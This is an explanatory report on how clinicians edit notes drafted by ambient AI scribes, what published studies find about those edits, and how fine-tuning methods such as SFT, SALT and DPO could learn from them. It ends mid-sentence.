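# Learning from clinician edits to AI-generated medical notes: feedback loops and what a model may absorb

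## What is a clinician's edit to an AI draft, and what is recorded of it?

An ambient AI scribe is software that records a clinical visit and drafts the medical note from the conversation. The clinician reads the draft, corrects errors, adds what is missing, rewords what is badly put, and signs the result, which goes into the patient's record. The differences between the draft and the signed note show where the clinician did not accept what the software wrote. Developers could train the next model on those differences so that it makes fewer of the same mistakes. Whether that works depends on what an edit is and how much of it the software records.

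### From the conversation to the signed note

Older dictation software transcribes what a doctor speaks into a microphone, whereas an AI scribe works from the conversation between doctor and patient. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, a paper on the Cleveland Clinic's rollout of such a tool, describes the usual process. The tool records the conversation with the patient's consent. A large language model, which produces text by predicting likely continuations, turns the recording into a formatted draft in the electronic health record. The clinician then reviews, edits and signs the draft.

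*Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*, from KFF Health News, describes one such visit. Jeannine Urban went for a half-hour checkup at a practice in Media, Pennsylvania, where her doctor, Dina Capalongo, talked with her while an AI scribe took notes. At the end, Capalongo showed her the summary, with sections for her medical history, the examination findings, and an assessment and treatment plan for her rheumatoid arthritis and hot flashes. In such visits, a phone usually records the conversation, and the doctor reviews and signs the note later.

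Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, describes how a phone recording becomes a draft note. The phone measures the sound thousands of times a second and stores the measurements as numbers. Speech recognition software converts the numbers into a transcript, choosing the words that best fit both the sound and the patterns in earlier data. Further processing splits the transcript by speaker and assigns each speaker a role, such as clinician, patient or relative. The language model then writes the draft from the transcript and from instructions about format. Each stage has only the output of the previous stage, so early mistakes are passed on. If the transcript attributes the doctor's question to the patient, the draft may present it as something the patient reported.

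Many notes follow the SOAP scheme, which divides them into subjective, objective, assessment and plan. The subjective part is the history, which covers what the patient reports about the complaint, past illnesses and medicines. The objective part holds examination findings and test results. The assessment gives the clinician's working impression, based on the first two parts, and the plan sets out what happens next. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a study of clinician edits, concentrates on the assessment and plan. The researchers were from two universities and Abridge, a US maker of scribes.

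A scribe can capture some of these parts more fully than others. The history is mostly talk, but doctors say little during an examination unless they narrate it, as Capalongo now does. With her stethoscope on a patient's neck, she might say aloud that she hears no "bruit", a murmur that could point to narrowed arteries. Doctors may never voice the reasoning behind an assessment.

### One sentence and its edits

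Take an invented example. The draft note contains this sentence:

> The patient has had right knee pain for three weeks and will take ibuprofen twice daily.

The doctor signs this one:

> Pt has had left knee pain for three weeks and will take acetaminophen twice daily because creatinine is high.

An edit pair is a draft note and the signed note made from it. In this example, each note is one sentence long. Suppose the patient said "left" during the visit but the software got it wrong, and a blood result came in after the patient had gone home. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear. A high level suggests that the kidneys are working poorly, and ibuprofen can make kidney function worse.

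Jeong and colleagues break such a pair into atomic edits, each the smallest change in a text that serves a single intention of the clinician. Two changes made for the same reason count as one edit, even if they are far apart in the sentence. The example contains three atomic edits.

| Change | Doctor's reason | Word operations | Support in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The patient" becomes "Pt" | Habit of abbreviating | 2 | Not relevant, since the clinical content stays the same |
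| "right" becomes "left" | The draft named the wrong knee | 1 | Yes |
| "ibuprofen" becomes "acetaminophen", and "because creatinine is high" appears | A blood result from after the visit | 5 | No |

The third column adds up to the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Here it is eight (one deletion, three substitutions and four insertions), against a draft of 16 words. Abridge counts errors in its transcripts the same way. *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, a white paper from the company by Oberst, Liang and Lipton, gives an example in which the software drops three words out of 24 and transcribes a fourth incorrectly, for an error rate of 4/24, or 0.167.

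Edit distance measures how much text changed, which is a poor guide to how much the change mattered. Correcting the wrong knee scores 1, less than the 2 for the abbreviation edit. Jeong and colleagues therefore treat distance measures as coarse proxies, and *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* raises a similar objection to scores for whole notes, which don't show what content the clinician changed.

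*Actionable Feedback* draws two further distinctions between edits. The switch from right to left is a grounded edit, a change of clinical content that the model's input supports. The kidney edit is ungrounded because nothing in the input supports it, although it is true and good medicine. "Pt" is a personal edit, which reflects the preference of a single clinician or group, whereas naming the correct knee is a global edit, which most clinicians would want.

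### What the software can log

The scribe's maker or the hospital can keep both the AI draft and the signed note, along with the signer's identity and timestamps. Kuhn points out that recordings, transcripts, drafts and metadata may all persist outside the clinical record. Hospitals already use time data. Bruce (2026) reports in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* that users of ambient AI there closed their charts up to 39% faster and cut their after-hours work by up to 16.6%. Such times are useful for judging workload, but they reveal little about any one edit, since a note may stay open for ten minutes because the clinician is reading carefully or because they are on the phone.

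The reason for an edit is usually not recorded. Jeong's team had both versions of the assessment and plan from 30,000 de-identified encounters, across more than 50 specialties, but still had to reconstruct what clinicians intended. They gave each pair to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which split the changes into atomic edits and described what the clinician probably meant by each. The model inferred these intentions from the two texts, and nobody asked the clinicians. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* draws on clinicians' own accounts and reports clinical, legal and workflow motives that its team's earlier comparison of drafts with signed notes had not explained.

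The log also lacks whatever the clinician knew from elsewhere. Kuhn lists gestures, side conversations, findings the clinician saw but did not voice, and tacit reasoning among the things a scribe can miss. Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a professor of colon and rectal surgery at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that narrating findings during an uncomfortable examination can frighten a patient, so she keeps them in mind and records them after the visit. If she adds them to a draft, the edit pair will look as though the software had missed something said during the visit.

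A transcript mainly preserves what a patient says, so it can lose information in the recording about how they say it. HealthDay (2026) carried a story in which Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, complained that Abridge's scribe is poor at picking up emotional tone. He said that with manic patients, how they speak matters more than what they say.

Unchanged text is ambiguous too. A sentence that the doctor checked and approved leaves the same trace as a sentence that the doctor skipped.

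### Ratings, comments and written instructions

Clinicians also give feedback through comments and star ratings, which Oberst and colleagues call "active" feedback. They call edits "passive" feedback because clinicians have to finish the note anyway, so editing takes no extra effort. Ratings run from one to five and are easy to average, but a developer can't tell from a rating which sentence was bad. Over three months, Abridge collected tens of thousands of ratings, with a mean of 4.3 for visits in English. Its Spanish-language average rose from 3.7 to 4.1 within the year.

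The white paper reports that free-text comments exposed problems such as the spelling of newly released drugs and the handling of infant visits, where the note must distinguish the parent from the patient, who cannot speak. Few people comment on every note, though. An edit supplies the exact replacement wording, but the reason for it has to be guessed.

Abridge also lets clinicians change a note by typing an instruction, for example to shorten the assessment and make the differential (the list of diagnoses under consideration) explicit. The instruction records what the clinician wanted, which a direct edit to the text does not, but it may not include the evidence behind the request.

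### Monitoring edits and training on them

A company that only monitors edits counts them, tracks the totals by specialty, language or software version, and has staff investigate anything unusual. The model changes only when engineers decide to change it. According to the white paper, a candidate upgrade at Abridge must get through automated tests, then a blinded comparison in which clinicians judge old and new notes side by side, and then a staged release during which the company keeps collecting edits and ratings.

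Training on the edits adjusts the numbers in a language model that determine how probable each next word is. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply the transcript with the signed note as the target, and training makes the signed wording more probable. In preference learning, they supply both the draft and the signed note and mark the signed one as better, which raises its probability relative to the draft. Neither method takes account of why the doctor made a change unless someone adds that information or removes unsuitable edits first.

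Either method, applied to the invented sentence, would push the model toward naming the correct knee, but also toward using one doctor's abbreviation and reporting a creatinine result that nobody mentioned during the visit.

### How many edits there are, and what companies do with them

Use of AI scribes has grown quickly, but surveys measure it in different ways. The latest figures come from a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 US clinicians. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 50% of primary care doctors have used AI to write clinical notes and 45% have used it to record and transcribe appointments. These figures include doctors who have done so even once, and some may have used a general chatbot rather than a scribe.

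Questions about current practice give lower numbers. TechTarget's *Survey* reports that 29% of the 3,151 physicians polled by the professional network Doximity were using voice-based documentation around the start of 2026. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that over 80% of physicians use AI at work in some form, but TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* reports that only 28% use it to document billing codes, charts or visit notes. TechTarget's totals for that survey differ somewhat from the association's own.

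British figures are further apart. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, found that 40% of 598 general practitioners used scribes and another 23% had used them before. In August 2025, *Ambient AI in primary care* had put current use at 14% of 1,003 respondents. Growth in use probably explains part of the gap, and differences in who chose to respond may explain some of the rest.

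Individual hospitals report heavier use. Stanford Health Care expected 30% of its clinicians to adopt its scribe by the spring of 2026, and 48% did, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned — in a good way*. Cleveland Clinic clinicians used theirs in more than 3.5 million encounters in the first year, PYMNTS reports. Abridge alone supports over 100 million conversations a year across more than 300 health systems, according to HIT Consultant (2026). If most of those end in a signed note, its product generates tens of millions of edit pairs a year. Jeong and colleagues note that real clinician edits to deployed tools are not publicly available, so outsiders cannot examine these pairs.

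It is hard to tell what the companies do with this material. Davis Liang, Abridge's director of applied science, told KFF Health News, in the story that HealthDay carried, that the company monitors edits, star ratings and free-text feedback after deployment. The white paper, which Liang co-wrote, goes a little further and calls edits "a rich signal for modeling purposes". Abridge's *Innovation at the Speed of Trust* attributes improvements across the company's models to deep analysis of real notes, with guidance from clinical partners. Abridge does not say in any of these statements that it uses signed notes as training targets. "Modeling" could mean that, or choosing between candidate models.

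*Actionable Feedback* does not settle the matter either. It used real product edits to identify types of edit, but ran its training experiments on simulated edits to public hospital records. Abridge is also building a new foundation model with the chipmaker NVIDIA. mHealthSpot's *Abridge launches a patient-centered AI platform* describes the training material as "de-identified clinical data", which may or may not include edits.

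Other vendors claim more. Dean Dalili, chief medical officer of DeepScribe, told Fox in *Customizing AI scribes is key to reducing clinician editing time* that his company trains its own language model and has the largest source of training data drawn from user notes. He did not mention comparing drafts with signed versions. *How AI Scribes Learn from Physician Edits*, a marketing article by Dave for S10.AI, makes the most explicit claim. It says that the system analyzes the difference between the generated and approved text and learns each physician's style, phrasing and patterns of diagnostic reasoning, and that the data stays inside that physician's profile or practice. The article also advertises 99.9% accuracy without citing a study, so its account of the learning deserves the same caution.

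Daniel Yang, vice president for AI at Kaiser Permanente, which uses Abridge's software, told KFF Health News that the technology learns from regular physician visits as it goes. He may have meant ordinary product updates. Neither his remark nor Liang's makes clear whether a Kaiser therapist's correction to a note will help train a later model.

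## What do clinicians change, how much, and why?

Most published comparisons of real AI drafts with signed notes come from UCI Health, the hospital and clinics of the University of California, Irvine. Researchers compared the two versions of tens of thousands of note sections and interviewed clinicians about why they edit. The studies cover overlapping periods at the same clinics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate hospitals. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians rated how dangerous the errors in AI drafts were.

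### What changes in the text

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, by Yawen Guo and colleagues at Irvine, examines 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, dated September 2024 to August 2025. The drafts came from two unnamed vendors. Every note in the sample had at least one edited section, so the study can't show how often clinicians sign a draft without editing it.

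A text-comparison program found 1,804 changes in 314 drafted sections: 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions. The researchers grouped these into 713 edit units. Each unit contains the whole sentences around a change, so it may reflect several intentions. Eight doctoral students then gave each unit every label that fit from a list of 11.

The edits mostly concerned clinical content. Tests, procedures and other orders appeared in 40.0% of units, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3%, diagnoses in 25.9%, past medical history in 18.9% and social circumstances in 17.8%. Swaps between lay and medical words appeared in only 7.2%, changes to abbreviations in 4.5%, changes in certainty in 4.1% and changes in politeness in 3.1%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because a unit could have several labels.

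Many of the clinical edits were small. One changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", which gives a usable dose for an epilepsy drug taken twice a day. Another changed a hospitalization to an emergency department visit. Other edits were long. One neurologist added a detailed injury history and rewrote the whole assessment, and a hand surgeon replaced general remarks with measurements for each finger.

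These percentages are approximate because the coders' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect), was 0.568, which the paper calls moderate. The paper also reports that clinicians often turned paragraphs into bullet points, moved surgical history under its own heading and cut repeated text, but none of the 11 labels covers these changes. The low figures for wording therefore leave out much of what most readers would call style.

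The team also did not check whether the software or the doctor was right. Without recordings, they could not tell whether the software had misheard the patient who went to the emergency department, the patient had misspoken, or the doctor had looked up the detail. According to the paper, most AI scribes cannot read the patient's chart. The software may therefore have had no way to catch even a misspelled name.

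### What clinicians say about their edits

*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* is based on interviews the same team held in January and February 2026 with 30 Irvine clinicians who used Abridge's scribe. Half worked in primary care and half in other specialties, and nearly all had used the scribe in more than 50 visits. They described their own editing habits and suggested reasons for sample edits from the earlier research.

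Of the 30 people interviewed, 17 talked about correcting errors, compared with 25 who talked about precision for their specialty, 25 who talked about coding, legal or evidentiary standards, and 26 who wanted a more professional or shorter note. These are counts of people who raised a subject, not of how often they make that kind of edit. The interviewers had also brought examples of several kinds of edit, which may have influenced the subjects people raised.

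The errors clinicians described often arose because other people were in the room. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. Another included a discussion of a chemotherapy order from when a nurse came in to ask about a different patient.

Specialists complained that drafts read like the work of a generalist. Rheumatologists, for instance, had to add whether a patient's disease activity was low, moderate or high. Several clinicians also put back "pertinent negatives", the symptoms a patient has denied having, which help rule out a diagnosis. They said they had asked about these during the visit but the software had left out the answers.

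Clinicians made some edits for billing reasons that would be hard to recognize as billing edits. An oncology clinician lists every detail of the consent discussion because the billing rules require more than anyone naturally says to a patient. Another clinician records treatments that the patient discussed but did not choose, because the time spent discussing them supports the charge. A neurosurgeon makes sure the history states how many weeks of physical therapy the patient has tried, because the insurer may otherwise refuse to approve the operation.

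Clinicians use the same hedging words out of legal caution and out of real doubt. One specialist had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of stating that the patient does not have lupus, as protection in case the patient turns out to have it. Others said the draft had turned a possibility they voiced during the visit into a fact, so they put the "possibly" back.

The coders' labels could not show such motives. If a doctor replaces "epilepsy" with "refractory focal epilepsy", the edit is labeled "diagnosis" whether the added detail is for the next neurologist or for the billing department.

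### Cutting text and translating it

If clinicians mostly edited drafts by replacing conversational terms with clinical ones, such as "high blood pressure" with "hypertension", developers could do much of that editing with a dictionary. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for these replacements in 71,173 pairs of drafted and final sections. The pairs came from 34,726 Irvine visits between December 2023 and April 2025, with 241 clinicians using Abridge's scribe.

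The researchers built a dictionary of 71,386 pairs of lay and clinical terms. They counted a replacement when a lay term disappeared from a section and the matching clinical term newly appeared there. They found 7,576 replacements, in 5.8% of sections. They report that this is about 1.2% of all lay-term deletions, but the deletions listed for the four section types total about 1.02 million, which would make the share 0.7%.

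Some of those replacements were hardly translations. Two of the most frequent were "therapy" to "treatment" (99 cases) and "medication" to "drug" (96 cases), while "high blood pressure" became "hypertension" in 10 sections and "brittle bones" became "osteoporosis" in one. The method also misses real translations, because it doesn't count rewordings that aren't in the dictionary or replacements where the lay term still appears elsewhere in the section. Still, translation would have to be many times more common than the count to account for much of the editing.

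Clinicians mostly make cuts. Between draft and final note, the number of lay terms fell by 28.1% and the number of clinical terms by 29.1%. If clinicians had mainly been translating lay terms into clinical ones, the number of clinical terms should have held steady or risen. These counts don't measure length, though, and the interview paper says that an earlier comparison by Guo's team found only modest shortening.

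Clinicians added more medical language to the assessment and plan, which holds their own reasoning, than to the history. In an average history section, they deleted about 19 lay terms and added about 5 clinical ones. In the assessment and plan, they deleted about 13 lay terms and added about 9 clinical ones.

The amount of editing varied widely between clinicians. Cho and colleagues used a computer to sort the 207 clinicians with enough notes into three groups. The largest group, 175 clinicians, removed a net average of 16.5 lay terms per section. Another 28 removed 133.2, which suggests they rewrote the draft, and four left the terms unchanged in every section. Differences between medical, surgical and primary care clinicians were not statistically significant, so personal habit probably matters more than specialty for this measure.

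### Do clinicians make notes less certain?

Several interviewees wanted drafts to hedge more by default, with words such as "likely", "may" or "possible" that signal doubt. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) used 62,811 pairs of sections from Irvine to check whether clinicians' edits add hedging.

When clinicians replaced text, they introduced hedging in 4,803 sections and removed all hedging from 3,135. The most common swap, made 71 times, was from "likely" to "possibly". The researchers conclude that editing tends to make notes more uncertain.

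The tendency to add hedges looks weaker after accounting for length. The replacement text contained 10,381 hedges, against 6,990 in the text it replaced, an increase of 49%. But it was also 43% longer, averaging 5.45 words per section against 3.8, so hedges per word barely changed. The list of hedging terms also includes "or" and "if", which don't always express doubt about a diagnosis.

The swaps from "likely" to "possibly" are better evidence, because each replaces one word with another and the reverse swap is not among the ten most frequent, but they are rare. Of the sections with a change in hedging that the researchers could score, 2,516 became more certain and 3,440 less certain, so clinicians adjust in both directions.

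Clinicians' additions do not always improve a note. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) checked drafts and final notes against a list of 251 stigmatizing terms and found that clinicians added such terms more often than they removed them.

### Errors and the amount of editing at UC Davis

The Irvine studies infer problems in the drafts from clinicians' edits, while in the Davis pilot, physicians also looked for problems directly. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on 31 volunteers who produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe in July and August 2024. They rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

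| Error | Meaning in the survey | Drafts affected | Drafts with a score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The draft lacks something the physician would have written | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | The draft contains inaccurate information that nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | The draft misuses or misattributes something that people did discuss | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
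| Bias | The draft includes or omits something that could lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

In all, 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error scored 4 or 5. The preprint, *Quality of clinical notes created by ambient-listening generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), gave 2.5%, which is also the published share for hallucinations alone.

Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were more often serious. Physicians gave a score of 4 to a draft that wrongly said the patient had diabetes and to one that told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain when that was not the plan. They gave a score of 2 for writing "echocardiogram" (an ultrasound scan of the heart) instead of "electrocardiogram" (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity).

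The survey defines an omission as information the physician would have included when writing the note without AI, whether or not anyone said it aloud, so a finding the physician saw but never mentioned would count as one. The ratings also depend on what physicians noticed in drafts of their own visits, since nobody checked the drafts against recordings.

The scribe's vendor supplied editing figures for 960 notes. The median note had 9.0% of its words changed, the middle half of notes fell between 2.5% and 21.9%, and 143 notes (14.9%) had no edits. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, a spread as wide as one would expect from the Irvine groups.

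The vendor calculates these percentages by dividing the number of word edits by the number of words in the final note. This exaggerates the effect of cutting, which is what the Irvine clinicians mostly did. If a doctor cuts a 200-word draft to 100 words and changes nothing else, the 100 deletions are divided by 100 final words, and the note counts as 100% changed even though half the draft survives. Adding 100 words to an otherwise unchanged 100-word draft counts as only a 50% change.

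### Edits to patient messages

Clinicians also edit AI-drafted replies to the messages that patients send through online portals. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In live settings, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they used. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and studies disagreed on whether they saved time.

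At a large New York health system, 75 professionals used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patient messages, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Changing the model's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* includes a 103-word draft reply to a patient with knee and elbow pain. The physician's reply was 59 words. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries but changed the substance. Physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and they sent longer messages.

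Shorter drafts may work better. Physicians quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) estimated that drafts of short messages save them about 25% of their time, because a small edit is easier than writing from scratch. This figure is their impression and was not measured. Research such as *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) tries to estimate how much editing a drafted reply will need, based on its content and themes.

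As with messages, drafted notes can be too long, and clinicians frequently change their substance. Discarded drafts are also a problem in both for anyone who wants to train on edits. A clinician who ignores a draft and writes something else leaves no usable edit pair, so the worst drafts may be missing from the data. Irvine clinicians could likewise choose which drafted sections to insert, and Zhou and colleagues had to drop 35,500 of their 98,311 pairs, some because the clinician's version was empty and others because the specialty was missing. Pleasantries matter much less in notes, which clinicians write mainly for each other.

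### Can the text reveal the reason?

Jeong and colleagues sort clinical edits by apparent intent into five types: correcting a fact, filling an omission, condensing, changing how specific a statement is, and changing how confident it is. The types don't include billing or legal protection, and comparing two versions of a text could hardly reveal either motive. When a neurosurgeon adds a mention of weeks of physical therapy for the insurer, the edit looks exactly like filling an omission.

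The table lists the clinicians' reasons for their edits next to what a reader could tell from the draft and the signed note alone. The creatinine result belongs to the invented sentence about knee pain. The other examples come from the Irvine content analysis and the interviews.

| Reason for the edit | Example | Does the text alone reveal the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The clinician removes a transplant that the spouse had, not the patient | Partly. The clinician rejected the statement, but the text does not show whether the software made the mistake |
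| Omission | The clinician adds a symptom that the patient denied having | No. A missed answer and a question that nobody asked aloud lead to the same insertion |
| Knowledge from outside the visit | A high creatinine result arrives later, and the clinician changes the painkiller | Rarely, unless the note gives the date or source of the result |
| Specialty precision | "Partial amputation" becomes "ray amputation", which removes a finger or toe together with the hand or foot bone behind it | Often, though billing can call for the same precision |
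| Legal protection | "Not lupus" becomes "low suspicion for lupus" | No. Honest doubt leads to the same wording |
| Billing | The clinician lists every detail of a consent discussion | No. The details may also be there for the patient's care |
| Style | "Right arm" becomes "R arm" | Usually, but not whether the habit belongs to one doctor or a whole department |

The transcript would settle some of these cases, such as whether the patient denied the symptom during the visit. Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45% of edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit, so comparing edits with the transcript would often be useful. The transcript helps much less with identifying edits made for legal protection or billing, because a clinician may have discussed every detail of the consent with the patient and still have recorded it only for the bill.

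### The size of an edit and its importance

The Davis vendor's formula counts correcting a dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, from 1,000 mg to 500 mg as a 0.25% change to a 400-word note. That correction protects the patient, as does fixing the wrong knee in the invented sentence. Turning a paragraph of the same note into bullet points might take 60 word edits, a 15% change, without changing any facts.

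Taylor's figures show a similar mismatch between specialties. Ear, nose and throat doctors changed the most text, with a median of 34.4% across 21 notes, yet they gave all 26 drafts they rated the top score for quality. Internists changed a median of 9.5% and gave scores as low as 1.4 out of 4. Only three ear, nose and throat doctors took part, and the drafts they rated may not be the ones whose edits were measured. Even so, their heavy editing does not look like an effort to fix dangerous errors.

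## How can an edit be turned into a training signal?

Methods for learning from edits work with the input to the model, the draft it produced and the signed note. They differ in which words they reward or penalize, and how strongly, so it helps to follow one edit through all of them. The invented draft from the knee visit was:

> The patient has had right knee pain for three weeks and will take ibuprofen twice daily.

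The doctor signed:

> Pt has had left knee pain for three weeks and will take acetaminophen twice daily because creatinine is high.

Assume that the transcript correctly has "left", so the language model wrote "right" by mistake, and that the doctor did say "ibuprofen" during the visit. The doctor kept 12 of the draft's 16 words and removed or replaced "The", "patient", "right" and "ibuprofen". The edit also introduced seven new words: "Pt", "left", "acetaminophen", "because", "creatinine", "is" and "high".

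A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the input and the text so far. The example treats each word as one token, so the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. In the formulas, x is the input (the transcript and any instructions), D is the draft, S is the signed note, and P(S | x) is the probability the model assigns to S given x. Logarithms are natural.

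### Supervised fine-tuning on the signed note

Supervised fine-tuning makes each word of the signed note more probable. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is:

> SFT loss = − Σ log P(Sₜ | x, S₁ … Sₜ₋₁)

Sₜ is the word at position t, and the bracket contains its probability given the input and the preceding words of the signed note. Σ adds up the logarithms for all 19 words. A word adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and it adds more the lower its probability was.

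Suppose that before training, the model gives "knee" a probability of 0.98, "left" 0.05 and "creatinine" 0.001. These words add 0.02, 3.0 and 6.9 to the loss. "Creatinine" adds the most because nothing in the transcript suggests it. Training can reduce the loss on "left" by making the model follow the transcript more closely. That doesn't work for "creatinine", so training instead makes blood results more probable in notes on visits where nobody mentioned any. Jeong and colleagues tested this effect.

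Because the draft does not appear in the formula, the model learns nothing about which words the doctor rejected, and training treats the switch to "Pt" the same as the switch to the correct knee. But supervised fine-tuning can use notes that the doctor signed unchanged, since the draft then becomes the target.

### Rewarding and penalizing single words

Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, proposed a method that does use the rejected words. They call it sequence alignment (un)likelihood training, or SALT. A program first lines up the draft and the signed note so that matching words stand opposite each other. This sorts the words into kept, deleted and added, with a replacement counting as a deletion plus an addition. Training then raises the probability of kept and added words and lowers that of deleted ones:

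> SALT loss = − a · Σ log p(kept) − b · Σ log p(added) − c · Σ log(1 − p(deleted))

Here p is the probability of the word at its place in the text, and developers choose the weights a, b and c. Kept words count once in the draft and once in the signed note, because different words may precede them. The last term grows as the model becomes more certain of a word that the doctor deleted. (One equation in the paper, as printed, penalizes added words as well. Its text describes rewarding them, and the formula here follows the text.)

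Suppose the model had given "right" a probability of 0.90 and the opening "The" 0.95. With equal weights, "right" adds 2.3 to the loss and "The" adds 3.0, so SALT penalizes a harmless article more than the word that names the wrong knee. It also penalizes "ibuprofen", although the draft recorded what the doctor had said. Yao and colleagues suggest restricting the alignment to medical terms, which would remove the penalty on "The" but not on "ibuprofen".

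The SALT experiments used real edits from data supplied by Abridge. Two of the researchers worked at Abridge and the third was an intern there. So Abridge researchers had trained experimental models on clinicians' edits by 2023, though the paper does not say whether any of these models reached customers.

The researchers started with T5-small, a small language model they had already trained on 52,000 doctor-patient conversations with annotated notes. The edits came from 215 visits that 10 physicians had recorded with a mobile app. Doctors and human scribes had corrected the drafts in their normal work, without instructions from the researchers. The researchers used 70 notes from seven physicians for training. The software summarizes each group of related remarks separately, so these notes yielded 1,279 training examples.

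The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many single words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Replay" means mixing some of the older conversations back into the training data.

| Training on the edits | Match with users' edited notes | Match with the older reference notes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 36.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.77 | 34.27 |
| SALT | 58.39 | 34.79 |
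| Supervised fine-tuning with replay | 59.57 | 35.55 |
| SALT with SALT-style replay | 60.43 | 36.26 |

SALT beat supervised fine-tuning by 0.62 points on the edited notes, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Replay made a bigger difference, because without it the model got worse at the older conversations (catastrophic forgetting). For a company that updates its model on last month's edits, the choice of which other data to include may matter more than the choice between SALT and supervised fine-tuning.

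Yao and colleagues also counted how often the retrained models repeated what users had deleted. SALT is meant to stop a model from repeating its mistakes, but it improved only slightly on supervised fine-tuning. Models trained with SALT repeated deleted words 5.4% less often and repeated deleted medical concepts 1.0% less often.

With the larger T5-large model, SALT without replay scored 63.47 on the edited notes, while supervised fine-tuning scored 64.28. Users had corrected drafts written by T5-small, so the words they deleted were not T5-large's own mistakes. The researchers lacked the resources to test anything bigger, and both models are tiny by present standards. The experiment is mostly of historical interest, as a rare test with real clinical edits.

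### Marking the signed note as the better one

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a form of preference learning. Its loss compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training:

> DPO loss = − log σ( β · [ log(P(S | x) / P₀(S | x)) − log(P(D | x) / P₀(D | x)) ] )

P₀ is the probability under the frozen copy. The first logarithm in the square brackets measures how much more probable the signed note has become since training began, and the second does the same for the draft. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities.

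Before training, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the signed sentence and halves that of the draft, the loss falls to 0.41 with β at 0.5. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it would fall by the same amount if the signed sentence became half as probable as before and the draft an eighth as probable. The model would then be less likely than before to write what the doctor signed.

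DPO also credits the signed sentence as a whole. "Pt", "left" and the clause about creatinine all distinguish it from the draft, so training favors all of them.

Developers usually collect preference pairs by having the model answer the same prompt twice, independently, and asking a person which answer is better. In an edit pair, the clinician makes the second text by revising the first, so the two are nearly the same. In Yao's data, users had changed 6.17% of the tokens, whereas reference notes that people wrote without seeing the drafts differed from them in 45.59%. Training on an edit pair raises the probability of a shared word, such as "knee", as part of the signed sentence and lowers it as part of the draft. These effects largely cancel out, and what remains depends on the few words the clinician changed.

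When both answers in a preference pair are sampled from the model, choosing one reinforces something the model already tends to write. A signed note can contain something the model would hardly ever have written, such as the creatinine result, and DPO then makes that content more likely.

When a doctor edits an AI draft, no one compares two finished notes. The developer infers a preference from the doctor's change, so the signed note is always treated as better, even if the edit made it worse. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) note in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that these differences from ordinary preference data affect both the theory of preference learning and its results in practice.

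A model trained with DPO learns nothing from a draft that the doctor signs unchanged, because the two texts are identical and the expression in square brackets is always zero. DPO would therefore have made no use of the unedited notes in the Davis pilot, some of which were presumably the best drafts.

Yao and colleagues compared DPO with SALT on the same clinical edits, using a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. SALT reached a ROUGE-1 score of 39.4, supervised fine-tuning 38.1, and DPO 37.9 or 37.2 depending on β. They attribute DPO's lower scores to the near-identical pairs. The results are consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it, because the comparison used only one small model and two settings of β.

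### Treating the number of edits as a cost

For the invented sentence, the edit distance is 8, or 0.5 after division by the 16 words of the draft. Developers can treat this number as a cost and use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes texts, each text gets a score, and training makes texts with good scores more probable. Misra and colleagues analyze this objective:

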